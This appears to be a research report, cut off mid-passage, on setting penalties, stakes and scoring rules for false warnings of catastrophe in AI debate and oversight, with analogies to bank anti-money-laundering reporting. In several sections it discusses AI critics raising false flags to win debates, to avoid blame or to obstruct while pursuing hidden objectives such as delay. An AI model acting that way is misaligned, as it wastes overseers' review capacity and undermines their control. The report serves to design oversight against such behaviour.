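# Penalties, stakes and graduated review for false warnings of catastrophe in AI oversight

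## Catastrophe flags and why false ones are cheap to raise

A catastrophe flag is a claim, made to an AI system's overseer, that a specific action or output would cause severe and irreversible harm. The flagger is usually a second AI system assigned to criticise the first, but it can also be a person. The overseer is the person or institution that sets the rules and bears the consequences of mistakes. The overseer may give a flag more weight than an ordinary objection, and may stop the action outright or hold it until someone has reviewed it. A judge, who can also be a person or a model, then upholds or rejects the flag.

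If raising a false flag carries no penalty, nothing keeps a flagger from raising flags it does not believe, and enough of them will overwhelm the reviewers or halt useful work. But a penalty may also keep the flagger quiet when the threat is real, which this report calls suppression.

### AI safety via debate

The practice of rewarding one AI system for finding fault with another owes much to debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. People can train a system by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, and debate is meant for tasks so hard that they cannot. Two AI systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater is rewarded for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's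 loss.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs only one line of attack and reply, rather than every argument for and against every destination, provided each side has picked its best move at each turn.

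The whole scheme depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Their own test used images of handwritten digits, with a judge model that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. Results with language have been mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate worked with strong human debaters but failed when GPT-4, a model from 2023, replaced them. When the debaters knew nothing that the judge did not, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge model directly. *How to Avoid Debate* also objects in principle that the method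 assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and real pairs may not fit that description.

### Why a warning of catastrophe might count for more

Irving and colleagues note that if Bob constructs an answer that would have bad consequences, Alice can warn about the risk while most of the answer stays hidden from the judge. But in the original game, her warning of disaster has the same standing as any other objection.

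One reason to give a catastrophe flag extra weight is that debate training offers only a limited assurance of safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe. Its central claim is that training can cap the proportion of misaligned outputs. That suits what the paper calls a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. But the cap gives no assurance about which errors remain, so where a single action could do irreparable harm, the overseer needs a safeguard that works on that action before it happens.

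Another hope is that catastrophes are easier to spot than truth is to establish. A judge must be satisfied with every part of a long plan to certify it, but needs only one bad part to condemn it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) states the general idea as the key hypothesis behind debate, not as a finding, that in many domains it may be easier to find the flaw in a wrong statement than to verify a right one. Whether an action would be disastrous is a narrower question still, since most flawed actions are not disastrous. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* builds a thought experiment on this question, assuming rather than showing that a detector could have a reasonable chance of catching all catastrophes and that a useful engineering assistant could never set it off.

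Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, has argued that the hope might hold for deliberate harm in particular. In a passage that awestover reproduces in online notes on his work, he reasons that a model can do something cleverly harmful only by using the parts of itself that training made clever. Those parts must also have run during training, under other conditions, so inspectors have something to find. An innocent mistake doesn't require those parts, so it leaves no such trace.

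*Learning with catastrophes*, an Alignment Forum post, raises the opposing worry that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. It proposes using a human and AI together as the judge, so that the judge is more competent than the system under examination. The worry is serious because a narrow question is no easier to answer than a broad one if the harm depends on a detail that nobody can read.

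Still, irreversible harm and a possibly easier question favour an asymmetric rule, in which a flag stops or delays the action before the judge is convinced, but the absence of a flag isn't taken as proof that the action is safe. In the extreme version, the flag is a veto that blocks the action without further review. Softer versions call for a recheck or a pause. Every version makes a flag more powerful than an ordinary objection, and so more tempting to misuse.

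### What a wrong abort costs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate protocol with a rule like this, and its payoffs are exact enough to check. One debater can abort the debate and demand an inspection of a disputed step. An abort alleges an error rather than a catastrophe, but the same incentives apply to catastrophe flags.

Debater A works through a task of T steps and claims that the final answer is yes, which debater B disputes. At each step, A states the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0, such as the probability that a human would answer yes to a question of judgement. The debaters then jointly draw a random number that sets the result to 1 with that probability. B sees the result and may abort. Suppose the task is to review studies on caffeine and learning, and A gives a three in four chance that a human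 would find a certain study flawed. If B aborts there, human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise B wins. If B never aborts, A wins if the result of the last step is 1, and B wins if it is 0.

A's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier (here called the judge) outputs 1, and B's is one minus that probability. If B aborts wrongly, the verifier outputs 1 and B receives zero, the same as if it had lost without aborting. The protocol adds no further penalty and keeps no record against B for the next debate.

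A wrong abort therefore forfeits whatever chance B had of winning by staying quiet. Early on, that chance may be worth protecting. At the last step, when a 1 has already been given, B is certain to lose by staying quiet, so aborting cannot leave it worse off. Against an honest A, an abort succeeds less than one time in fifty, through bad luck in the sampling, and never when the step is purely mechanical.

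The same holds for flags in general. Let a flagger gain R if the judge upholds its flag and lose L if the judge rejects it, with zero for silence. If p is the chance that the judge upholds the flag, raising it is worth

pR − (1 − p)L.

If L is zero, this is positive for every p above zero. Only a penalty raises that threshold, by an amount that depends on the penalty's size relative to R.

Even a B who is right about the question faces this temptation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for tasks where up to a third of honest runs return yes although the correct answer is no. A truthful B will therefore sometimes face a losing final result and have nothing to lose by trying to overturn it.

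For the overseer, however, aborts account for all of the human review, because the verifier in this protocol consults humans only if B aborts. The amount of review per abort does not grow with the length of the task, but on the paper's constants a single abort over a question of human judgement requires about 20 million samples even in an easy case (K = 1, where K measures how far small shifts in judgement can move the final answer). A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The figure is therefore not a suitable basis for planning staffing, but the division of work between B and the overseer does not depend on it.

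Letting B abort without penalty does little harm to the verdicts during training. When the correct answer is yes, an honest A still wins more than 60% of the time against any B, even one that aborts for no good reason, because B can abort only once per debate and the check that follows is accurate. After training, however, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without human feedback and trust A's output unless B aborts. B could then veto A's output by aborting, and no human would find out whether the abort was justified.

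Some versions require the challenger to object. In a simpler protocol from the same paper, A writes out its entire working and B must name the location of a supposed mistake, whether or not there is one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) likewise require Bob either to show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or to contest one of her sub-claims. When Alice is fully honest, each such debate produces a false objection by design. This is harmless when the objection only selects what the judge will read, but it would be a poor rule if every objection held up an action. In the text of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe the abort protocol as one where A wins whenever B does not abort, although their formal statement keeps the last-step rule. Under the looser description, B would lose nothing by aborting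 falsely in any debate, since B could win no other way.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that the original debate proposal had judges vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. In a zero-sum game, however, the heaviest available sanction is losing, which can't deter a debater that is about to lose anyway. *AI safety via debate* identifies a related problem with admissions of ignorance, which is that debate becomes useless if a debater can successfully plead ignorance on any question. Its remedy is to make the debater argue that its ignorance is justified, and a catastrophe flag raised without supporting argument needs a rule at least as strict.

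### Where false flags come from

Only some false flags are frivolous, meaning that the flagger does not believe the danger is likely enough to justify the response. A deterrent that works on one kind of false flag can be useless or harmful against another.

The obvious reason to raise a false flag is to win the debate. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) models debaters that only want the judge to choose them and that adapt to whatever rule the judge announces. If the rule favours flags, they will raise them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a category for AI critics' fabricated objections to a correct answer, but counting these errors does not show whether a critic invented an objection or was confused. The prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a work on training models with AI feedback, tries to prevent false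 objections. It tells the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who must confirm correct solutions, and it describes getting the other side unfairly penalised as a failure of the role. But the instruction attaches no penalty to a false objection, and if the reward still goes to the winner, training will work against the instruction.

A flagger may also raise false flags to avoid blame. If the overseer punishes it for any catastrophe it let through but never for a false alarm, staying silent has a negative expected value instead of zero, and flagging everything becomes the safe policy. This incentive can arise without a contest, and it applies to a human safety officer as much as to a model.

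False flags can also be used for obstruction. Someone who wants to stop an action, or to keep reviewers too busy to notice something else, benefits from the delay even when the judge rejects the flag. This fits a framework from Holland and colleagues, in which an agent can pursue a hidden objective while keeping up its score on the official task. Their worked example is a debater that leaks information through the transcript, but the hidden objective could also be delay. Reducing the flagger's reward will not help much if the flagger wasn't seeking that reward. The argument that blame and obstruction lead to false flags is based on incentives, not on observations of AI critics.

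Honest errors are the difficult case. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest B checks A by drawing its own samples, which can mislead it. The protocol keeps the chance of a wrong abort against an accurate A below 1 in 50T at each step, and so below 1 in 50 over a debate of T steps. In other designs, an honest challenger can fail far more often. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if a majority of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob contests one paper at random from her two thirds, so his chance of picking a mislabelled one may be as low as a sixth divided by two thirds, or one in four. The judge can therefore reject his challenge up to three times in four, even though he is right that Alice's claim is false. Li and colleagues deal with this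 by running the debate many times. A penalty on every rejected challenge would fall mainly on a challenger who had done nothing wrong. The problem is worse when the flaw in an argument is so well hidden that the challenger can only guess where it is.

Critics also endorse wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 85 to 100 percent of the reviews with this error were cases where the critic had accepted the other model's framing instead of checking it against the problem. A deterrent against false flags that makes such critics more agreeable would add to these errors, which matter most.

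### The base-rate problem

Incentives aside, most flags will be false because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a system performs 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are catastrophic, and the flagger catches 9 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless actions. It then raises about 10,000 false flags and 9 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 9 | 1 | 10 |
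| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

Of roughly 10,009 flags, nine are true, or about one in 1,112. A judge who rejected every flag unread would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but would miss all nine disasters.

Catching more catastrophes barely raises the share of flags that are true. Even if the flagger caught all ten, only about one flag in 1,000 would be true. Lowering the false-flag rate matters much more. Cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would make about one flag in 112 true. For a flag to be as likely true as false, the flagger could raise only one false alarm in about 111,000 harmless actions. When raising a flag carries no penalty, the false-flag rate tends to rise, and at 10 percent only about one flag in 11,000 is true.

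Under a veto, the 10,000 false flags in the table block 1 percent of all harmless work. If someone instead spends ten minutes reviewing each flag, the reviews take nearly 1,700 hours. That time is hard to find. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large software projects was already scarce before AI agents began to submit changes.

These burdens have to be weighed against missed catastrophes. On the table's numbers, reading every flag is worthwhile if preventing one catastrophe is worth more than 1,112 reviews, and preventing any real catastrophe is worth far more than that. A low hit rate alone is therefore no reason to discourage flags, but limited review capacity can be. If the reviewers can read only 1,000 flags, chosen at random, they will reach on average fewer than one of the nine true ones. If a deterrent removes 9,000 of the false flags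 but also suppresses one true one, the same reviewers can read nearly all of the remaining 1,008 and catch about eight catastrophes. For an overseer who already had the staff to read all 10,009 flags, the same deterrent saves 9,001 reviews but lets one more catastrophe happen.

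## How large the penalty for a false flag should be

The flagging threshold is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which raising a flag is worthwhile for the flagger. The penalty for a false flag is the right size when this threshold equals the lowest probability at which responding to a flag is worthwhile for the overseer.

### The flagger's threshold

As before, R is the flagger's gain from an upheld flag and L its loss from a rejected one. Assume that the judge is always right, so that p, the chance that the judge upholds the flag, is also the probability that the action is catastrophic. (Real judges err, which changes the formula.) Assume too that the flagger is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff. Flagging then pays when

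pR − (1 − p)L > 0, or equivalently p > L/(R + L).

The flagger's threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward, L/R. If the penalty is a tenth of the reward, the flagger raises a warning when it is more than about 9 percent sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it waits until it is 90 percent sure. An overseer who wants a threshold of t should set L/R to t/(1 − t).

Risk-neutrality is a reasonable first guess for an AI critic that has learned to maximise expected reward, but a poor one for an employee whose job is at stake. A flagger that weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains has a threshold of 2L/(R + 2L). If the penalty is a tenth of the reward, this threshold is about 17 percent, compared with 9 percent for a risk-neutral flagger. A penalty that works for a model may therefore deter a person from raising a warning.

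### The overseer's threshold

Let D be the loss from a missed catastrophe and c the cost of a review, including the delay. Suppose that a review always reveals the truth in time to stop the action. Without a review the overseer expects to lose pD, and with one it loses c. The review therefore pays when

p > c/D.

If missing a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as conducting a review, the overseer should want a warning whenever the chance of catastrophe is above one in 1,000.

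A veto is a different matter, because a wrongful block destroys the value of the action, V. Blocking costs (1 − p)V on average and letting the action proceed costs pD, so blocking pays when

p > V/(V + D).

When V is 100 and D is 1,000, that is again 1/11, or about 9 percent. The overseer should require far more confidence to block than to review.

These formulas hold only if the response works. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) derives a similar threshold for an authority deciding whether to order people out of a building. In its model, some people may ignore the order, and some who leave may still be harmed, so danger must be more likely before the order is worth giving. By the same reasoning, a review that catches only half of real catastrophes is worth doing only when the probability of catastrophe is above 2c/D, which doubles the threshold to 0.2 percent.

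### Matching the penalty to the response

Setting the flagger's threshold equal to the overseer's gives the right ratio of penalty to reward for each response. The table uses D = 1,000, c = 1 and V = 100.

| What a flag triggers | Threshold the overseer wants | In numbers | Right L/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | c/D | 0.1 percent | c/(D − c) = 1/999 |
| Veto | V/(V + D) | 9.1 percent | V/D = 1/10 |

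Both ratios result from setting the penalty for a false flag equal to the overseer's loss from it, and the reward for a true flag equal to the overseer's gain. Under a veto, the penalty is V and the reward is D. Under a review, the penalty is c and the reward is D − c, because the overseer loses c to the review even when the flag is true. The overseer can scale down the penalty and the reward by the same factor without changing the threshold.

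Using the same penalty for false flags that trigger a veto and those that trigger a review causes large losses. If the overseer applies the veto penalty to flags that only trigger a review, a flagger who thinks an action has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe stays silent. The overseer then bears an expected loss of 50 to avoid a review, which would lose it only 1. If it applies the review penalty to vetoes, a flagger who sees a 1 percent chance of catastrophe blocks the action, which loses 99 on average to avoid an expected loss of 10.

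Setting the reward for a correct flag equal to the penalty for a false one suppresses every warning held with less than 50 percent confidence. At 40 percent confidence, staying silent has an expected loss of 400, compared with 1 for a review or 60 for a block. The penalty must depend on the response that the flag triggers, so an overseer with several responses needs several penalties, unless it lets the flagger choose its own stake.

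A small penalty may be enough to make review worthwhile. At these values, reading all 10,009 flags in the earlier example is not quite worth the effort. A light penalty that deterred only the flags the flagger considered less than one in 1,000 likely to be true would make the rest worth reading, provided that the flagger's probabilities are informative.

D will usually be a guess, so the penalty for a review flag may be set too low or too high. Setting it too low wastes at most one review per unnecessary flag, while a single warning suppressed by too high a penalty can lead to a loss hundreds of times larger. Low-probability flags are likely to be far more numerous, so the small losses can still add up. Even so, an overseer who is unsure of D should err towards the lower penalty as long as the reviewers can keep up.

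The absolute size of the payments matters when the flagger wants something besides the reward. If a flagger wants to obstruct and values delay itself at B, its threshold falls to (L − B)/(R + L), and once B exceeds L it will flag anything. With R = 999 and L = 1, any B above 1 defeats the penalty. Multiplying both payments by 100 largely solves the problem, since a B of 1 then leaves the threshold at 99/100,000, still about one in 1,000.

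### The same rule in marking language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach the t/(1 − t) formula from a different problem. They argue that language models bluff partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help, just as a flag can only help when L is zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers simply as right or wrong.

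They propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the model would score best by answering whenever it was more than two-thirds confident.

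These thresholds suit factual questions, where a confident falsehood is worse than admitting ignorance. Catastrophe flags need a very low threshold, because silence is the more dangerous mistake. For a threshold of 0.1 percent, the same formula gives a penalty of 1/999. An overseer who used an exam-style penalty of 1 or more would suppress most of the warnings worth reviewing.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. An overseer of catastrophe flags must choose its threshold more carefully, but it has an advantage over someone writing a general test because it chooses the response to a flag and can estimate c and V for that response.

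Stating the threshold also makes it possible to check whether a model answers only when it is confident enough. Kalai and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing the model's correct and incorrect answers across several stated thresholds. They leave open whether existing models would pass, a question that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* partly answers.

In that 2026 work, Gemma 27B, a language model from Google, was told how confident it should be before answering rather than abstaining. Without a stated threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6 percent. With one, it gave its confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 of a point of threshold, which made the model somewhat too reluctant to answer. A flagger with the same reluctance would suppress warnings. The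 test also sorted confidence into bands between 30 and 100 percent, so it is little evidence of whether a model can tell a danger of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, which a review penalty relies on it to do.

### Penalties for staying silent

An overseer worried about suppression could also punish silence. Let M be the penalty for having stayed silent before a catastrophe. Silence is then worth −pM instead of zero, and flagging pays when

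p > L/(R + L + M).

With R = 10 and L = 1, the threshold is 9.1 percent if M is zero. It falls to 4.8 percent if M is 10 and to 0.1 percent if M is 989. The reward and the silence penalty enter the formula only as a sum, so adding 989 to either has the same effect on the decision to flag.

The two differ in practice because the overseer can impose M only after discovering a catastrophe that nobody flagged. That is possible in training, where the overseer can plant dangerous actions and knows which they are, but after an irreversible disaster the penalty comes too late to help. The effective size of M also depends on the detection rate. If the overseer finds only one missed catastrophe in ten, a nominal penalty of 100 gives the flagger an expected penalty of 10. Doubling the number of audits then doubles the effective penalty, and the overseer has to halve the nominal amount to keep the threshold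 the same.

### When banks cry wolf

US banks face heavy penalties for failing to report suspected money laundering and almost none for false alarms. Since 1996, they have had to file a suspicious activity report on any activity they consider suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which passes them to investigators.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models a system in which the government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that is later prosecuted as money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The only burden a report places on the bank is the work of filing it, which FinCEN estimates takes between half an hour and three hours.

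Let k be the cost of filing, q the chance that the government uncovers an unreported case, and F the fine. The bank reports when pqF exceeds k, or

p > k/(qF).

This is the formula for penalised silence with M = qF. The bank pays k even when its report is right, so L is k and R is −k, which cancel in the denominator. Suppose, using invented figures, that filing costs $100 and the government uncovers one unreported case in ten. A fine of $100,000 makes the bank report anything above a 1 percent chance of laundering. A $10 million fine lowers the threshold to one in 10,000.

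Takáts assumes that a bank can't reliably convey in a short report how suspicious it is, so investigators see only whether it reported. Without this limit, extra reports would do no harm. Suppose that one transfer in ten is laundering and that the bank's monitoring classifies 90 percent of transfers correctly. Laundering then accounts for half of the transfers that look suspicious and about 1.2 percent of those that look clean. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, a report raises the investigators' estimate of the chance of laundering from 10 to 50 percent. If it reports everything, the estimate stays at 10 percent. In Takáts's model the government investigates harder when its estimate is higher, and with these figures selective reporting produces about 4.5 times as many prosecutions as reporting everything.

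Fines can also be too low to make the bank monitor. As fines rise, prosecutions therefore increase at first and later fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the Information Laffer curve, after the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. Society is worse off at the high end than with no fines, because it also pays for monitoring and filing that give investigators no information.

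A suitable fine may not exist. In the example, one exists only if monitoring a transfer costs at most 7.2 times as much as filing a report. If monitoring costs 20 times as much, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor transfers also makes it report every transfer it monitors. Takáts proposes charging a fee for each report. A fee that triples the cost of filing raises the limit to 21.6 times the original filing cost, so a suitable fine exists again. He suggests that the government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so that each report still costs the bank money but the industry is no poorer. He also proposes lower fines and a safe harbour, a period in which banks with a good reporting record would face no fines.

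The overseer can charge a fee for a catastrophe flag without deciding whether the flag was true. With a fee of f on every flag, the threshold becomes (L + f)/(R + L + M). If the flagger earns D for a true flag, pays the review cost c as a fee and faces no other penalty, this equals c/D, the threshold the overseer wants. But the flagger has to pay for true warnings too, so one that can't afford the fee, or doubts it will ever receive the reward, will stay silent.

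### How good the evidence is

Takáts supports the theory with US data. FinCEN's fines for failures to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were starting to think they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

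This fits the theory but does not prove it. The figures are national trends with no comparison group, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. FinCEN's own fines began only after prosecutions had peaked, although a broader measure of fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Takáts acknowledges that the evidence is scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

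Better-controlled evidence from Italy points the other way. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared reporting before and after inspections, using data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks had been reporting too little, since more pressure produces better information on the rising part of Takáts's curve. The Italian result shows that pressure to report can produce useful reports as well as noise.

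American reports also still have some use. According to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, nearly 80 percent of investigations by the US tax authority's criminal arm had primary subjects associated with suspicious activity reports. The figure doesn't show how many of those investigations began with a report, or how many other reports led to nothing.

The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing, to more than 4.1 million in 2025. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of these (Forvis Mazars, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, 2026). In June 2026 US lawmakers complained to FinCEN that current enforcement drives resources into "liability mitigation" (Orrick, 2026). FinCEN had already proposed a rule that would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness. The bureau accepts that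 no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction (National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). Its director, Gacki (2026), told Congress in July that it does not want institutions to spend time and money on reports of little or no value to law enforcement. In the terms used here, these are attempts to reduce M.

### Paying for early and accurate warnings

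Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, address the opposite worry, that banks will report too little. When banks pool their detection work, a bank that reports strong suspicions may bring costly investigations on itself and reveal information to competitors, while the other banks share the benefit. Ni, Zheng and Birge propose paying banks for accuracy.

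Each bank gives every transaction a probability of being illicit. Once the outcome is known, the bank receives credit in proportion to 1 − (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an illicit transaction and 0 for a harmless one. This is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected reward for reporting one's true probability. For three transactions with true probabilities of 60, 70 and 80 percent, honest reports earn an average total of 2.39 units of credit, while lowering each report by a fifth earns 2.33. (The paper prints 2.357 for the lowered reports, but its formula gives 2.33.) The bank earns credit for every period before the outcome is known, so accurate early reports earn credit for more periods, although earlier periods carry less weight.

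Ni and colleagues use 1.4 million synthetic transactions to illustrate the value of honest reporting. When the banks reported truthfully, the pooled system missed 10.4 percent of illicit transactions and wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of harmless ones. When they under-reported, it missed 19.8 percent and wrongly flagged 4.1 percent. The researchers imposed the under-reporting by scaling down the banks' model parameters, so the test shows the benefit of honest reporting but not whether the payments would lead banks to report honestly.

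The payments would produce accurate reports only if the scheme also scores harmless transactions. Ni and colleagues describe giving a bank credit when a transaction turns out to be illicit. If only those transactions earned credit, a bank would do best by always reporting a 100 percent probability, so the scheme would reward false alarms. Their proof also requires that a bank's report not affect whether the truth about a transaction is discovered. Catastrophe flags fail this condition whenever the overseer reviews only flagged actions, because it then learns nothing about dangers the flagger did not report. To reward accuracy, the overseer would also have to audit some unflagged actions at random.

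## Making the flagger stake reward on its claim

When the overseer sets the penalty for a rejected flag in advance, the flagger risks the same loss on a doubtful warning as on a confident one. A stake lets the flagger choose how much of its own reward to put at risk. A larger stake then signals greater confidence, and the overseer can match its response to the amount.

### How the size of a stake can show confidence

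Fixed odds do not produce this signal. Suppose a flagger who stakes x gains 9x if the judge upholds the flag and loses x if the judge rejects it. Its expected payoff is

9px − (1 − p)x = (10p − 1)x.

If the flagger's probability is above 10 percent, every extra unit of stake raises this payoff, so a risk-neutral flagger stakes as much as the rules allow. Below 10 percent, it stakes nothing. A flagger that is 11 percent sure and one that is 99 percent sure make the same bet, so the overseer learns no more than it would from a fixed penalty.

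To get different stakes from these two, the overseer has to offer worse odds on each additional unit. Under a quadratic rule, the flagger picks a stake x between 0 and 1, gains 2x − x² if the judge upholds the flag, and loses x² if the judge rejects it. The expected payoff is

p(2x − x²) − (1 − p)x² = 2px − x²,

which is highest when x equals p. The best stake is therefore the flagger's own probability.

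The rule works because choosing a stake is equivalent to deciding on a series of very small flags. Raising the stake slightly above x adds to the possible gain in proportion to 1 − x and to the possible loss in proportion to x. That increment has a penalty-to-reward ratio of x/(1 − x), so it is worth accepting only if the flagger's probability is above x. The flagger therefore raises the stake until it equals its own probability.

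This is a proper scoring rule, the quadratic score that Ni and colleagues would pay to banks, shifted so that a flagger that stays silent earns zero. It gives the flagger a reason to report its probability that the judge will uphold the flag, which differs from its probability of catastrophe if the judge makes mistakes. It also assumes that the flagger is risk-neutral. If the flagger's probability is p but it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it does best to stake p/(2 − p), which is about 1 percent when p is 2 percent. An overseer who read that stake as the flagger's probability would underestimate the danger by about half.

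### Paying for low-probability warnings

When the flagger stakes its true probability p, its average reward under the quadratic rule is p². A warning it considers 90 percent likely to be true earns 0.81 on average, and one it considers 2 percent likely earns 0.0004, about 2,000 times less. In theory the flagger should still raise the weaker warning, because the reward is above zero, but even a small burden can outweigh it. If raising a flag takes effort equivalent to 0.001 of reward, the flagger stays silent below about 3.2 percent, even though the overseer in the earlier example wants to review anything above 0.1 percent.

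A logarithmic rule handles low probabilities better. Suppose the overseer sets a baseline of 1 in 10,000, its estimate of the danger when nobody has raised a flag. A flagger who states probability x receives ln(x/0.0001) if the judge upholds the flag and ln((1 − x)/0.9999) if the judge rejects it. A flagger who states 2 percent gains 5.3 if upheld and loses 0.02 if rejected. The flagger again does best by stating the true probability. The expected gains are as follows.

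| Flagger's probability | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.000001 | 0.0014 |
| 2 percent | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| 90 percent | 0.81 | 8.0 |

The logarithmic payments are larger in every row, so the fair comparison is how much each rule's payments change between rows. A 2 percent warning earns about 1 percent of what a 90 percent warning earns under the logarithmic rule, compared with 0.05 percent under the quadratic rule. If the overseer scales the logarithmic rule down so that both rules pay the same at 90 percent, the effort of 0.001 deters only warnings below about 0.4 percent. The quadratic rule gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, while the logarithmic rule puts much of its weight near zero, where the threshold for review lies.

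The drawback is that a flagger who claims certainty and turns out to be wrong loses an infinite amount. Capping the stated probability at 99 percent limits the loss to 4.6. The overseer loses little useful information, since it would respond to 99 and 99.99 percent in almost the same way. The overseer should also refuse stated probabilities below the baseline. Otherwise a flagger could collect 0.0001 for each harmless action it declares harmless, which over a million actions adds up to as much as a dozen warnings at 90 percent.

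### Whether models stake what they believe

These rules assume that the flagger can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right, which untrained models in debates do not seem to do. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates between ten language models on six policy motions. After each speech, every model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Since only one side can win, the two bets should add up to about 100.

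The models' average bet was 72.9 percent before they saw any opposing argument and 83.3 percent at the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides finished above 75 percent. A strong model might reasonably expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, the models started at an average of 50 percent and rose to 57.1.

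When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, the models' confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1 percent. This instruction would be easy to add to any flagger's prompt, though it slowed the rise in confidence without removing the initial overconfidence. When both debaters could see the bets, and a model's private reasoning included a number, the bet differed from that number 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent in the private debates between different models. A flagger whose opponent can see its stake might likewise use the stake to bluff.

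Prasad and Nguyen could not establish which side had really won. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, and the side opposing the motion won about 70 percent of the time. The main finding does not depend on who won, because two opponents who each bet 80 percent on winning cannot both be right. But the ten models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not train them to bet well. Confidence in winning an argument is also different from confidence that an action is dangerous.

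Under the quadratic rule, overconfidence reduces the flagger's expected payoff by the square of the error. If a debater has an even chance of winning and stakes 83 percent, it expects about 0.14, instead of the 0.25 it would expect from staking 50 percent. At low probabilities, overconfidence can turn an expected gain into a loss, because any stake above twice the true probability has a negative expected payoff. For example, a flagger that stakes 10 percent on a danger with a 2 percent probability expects to lose 0.006. Training on these payoffs could teach an overconfident flagger to stake less or to stop flagging.

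The best evidence on training comes from a reward identical to the quadratic stake rule. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence q in each answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between q and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A correct answer therefore earned 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earned −q².

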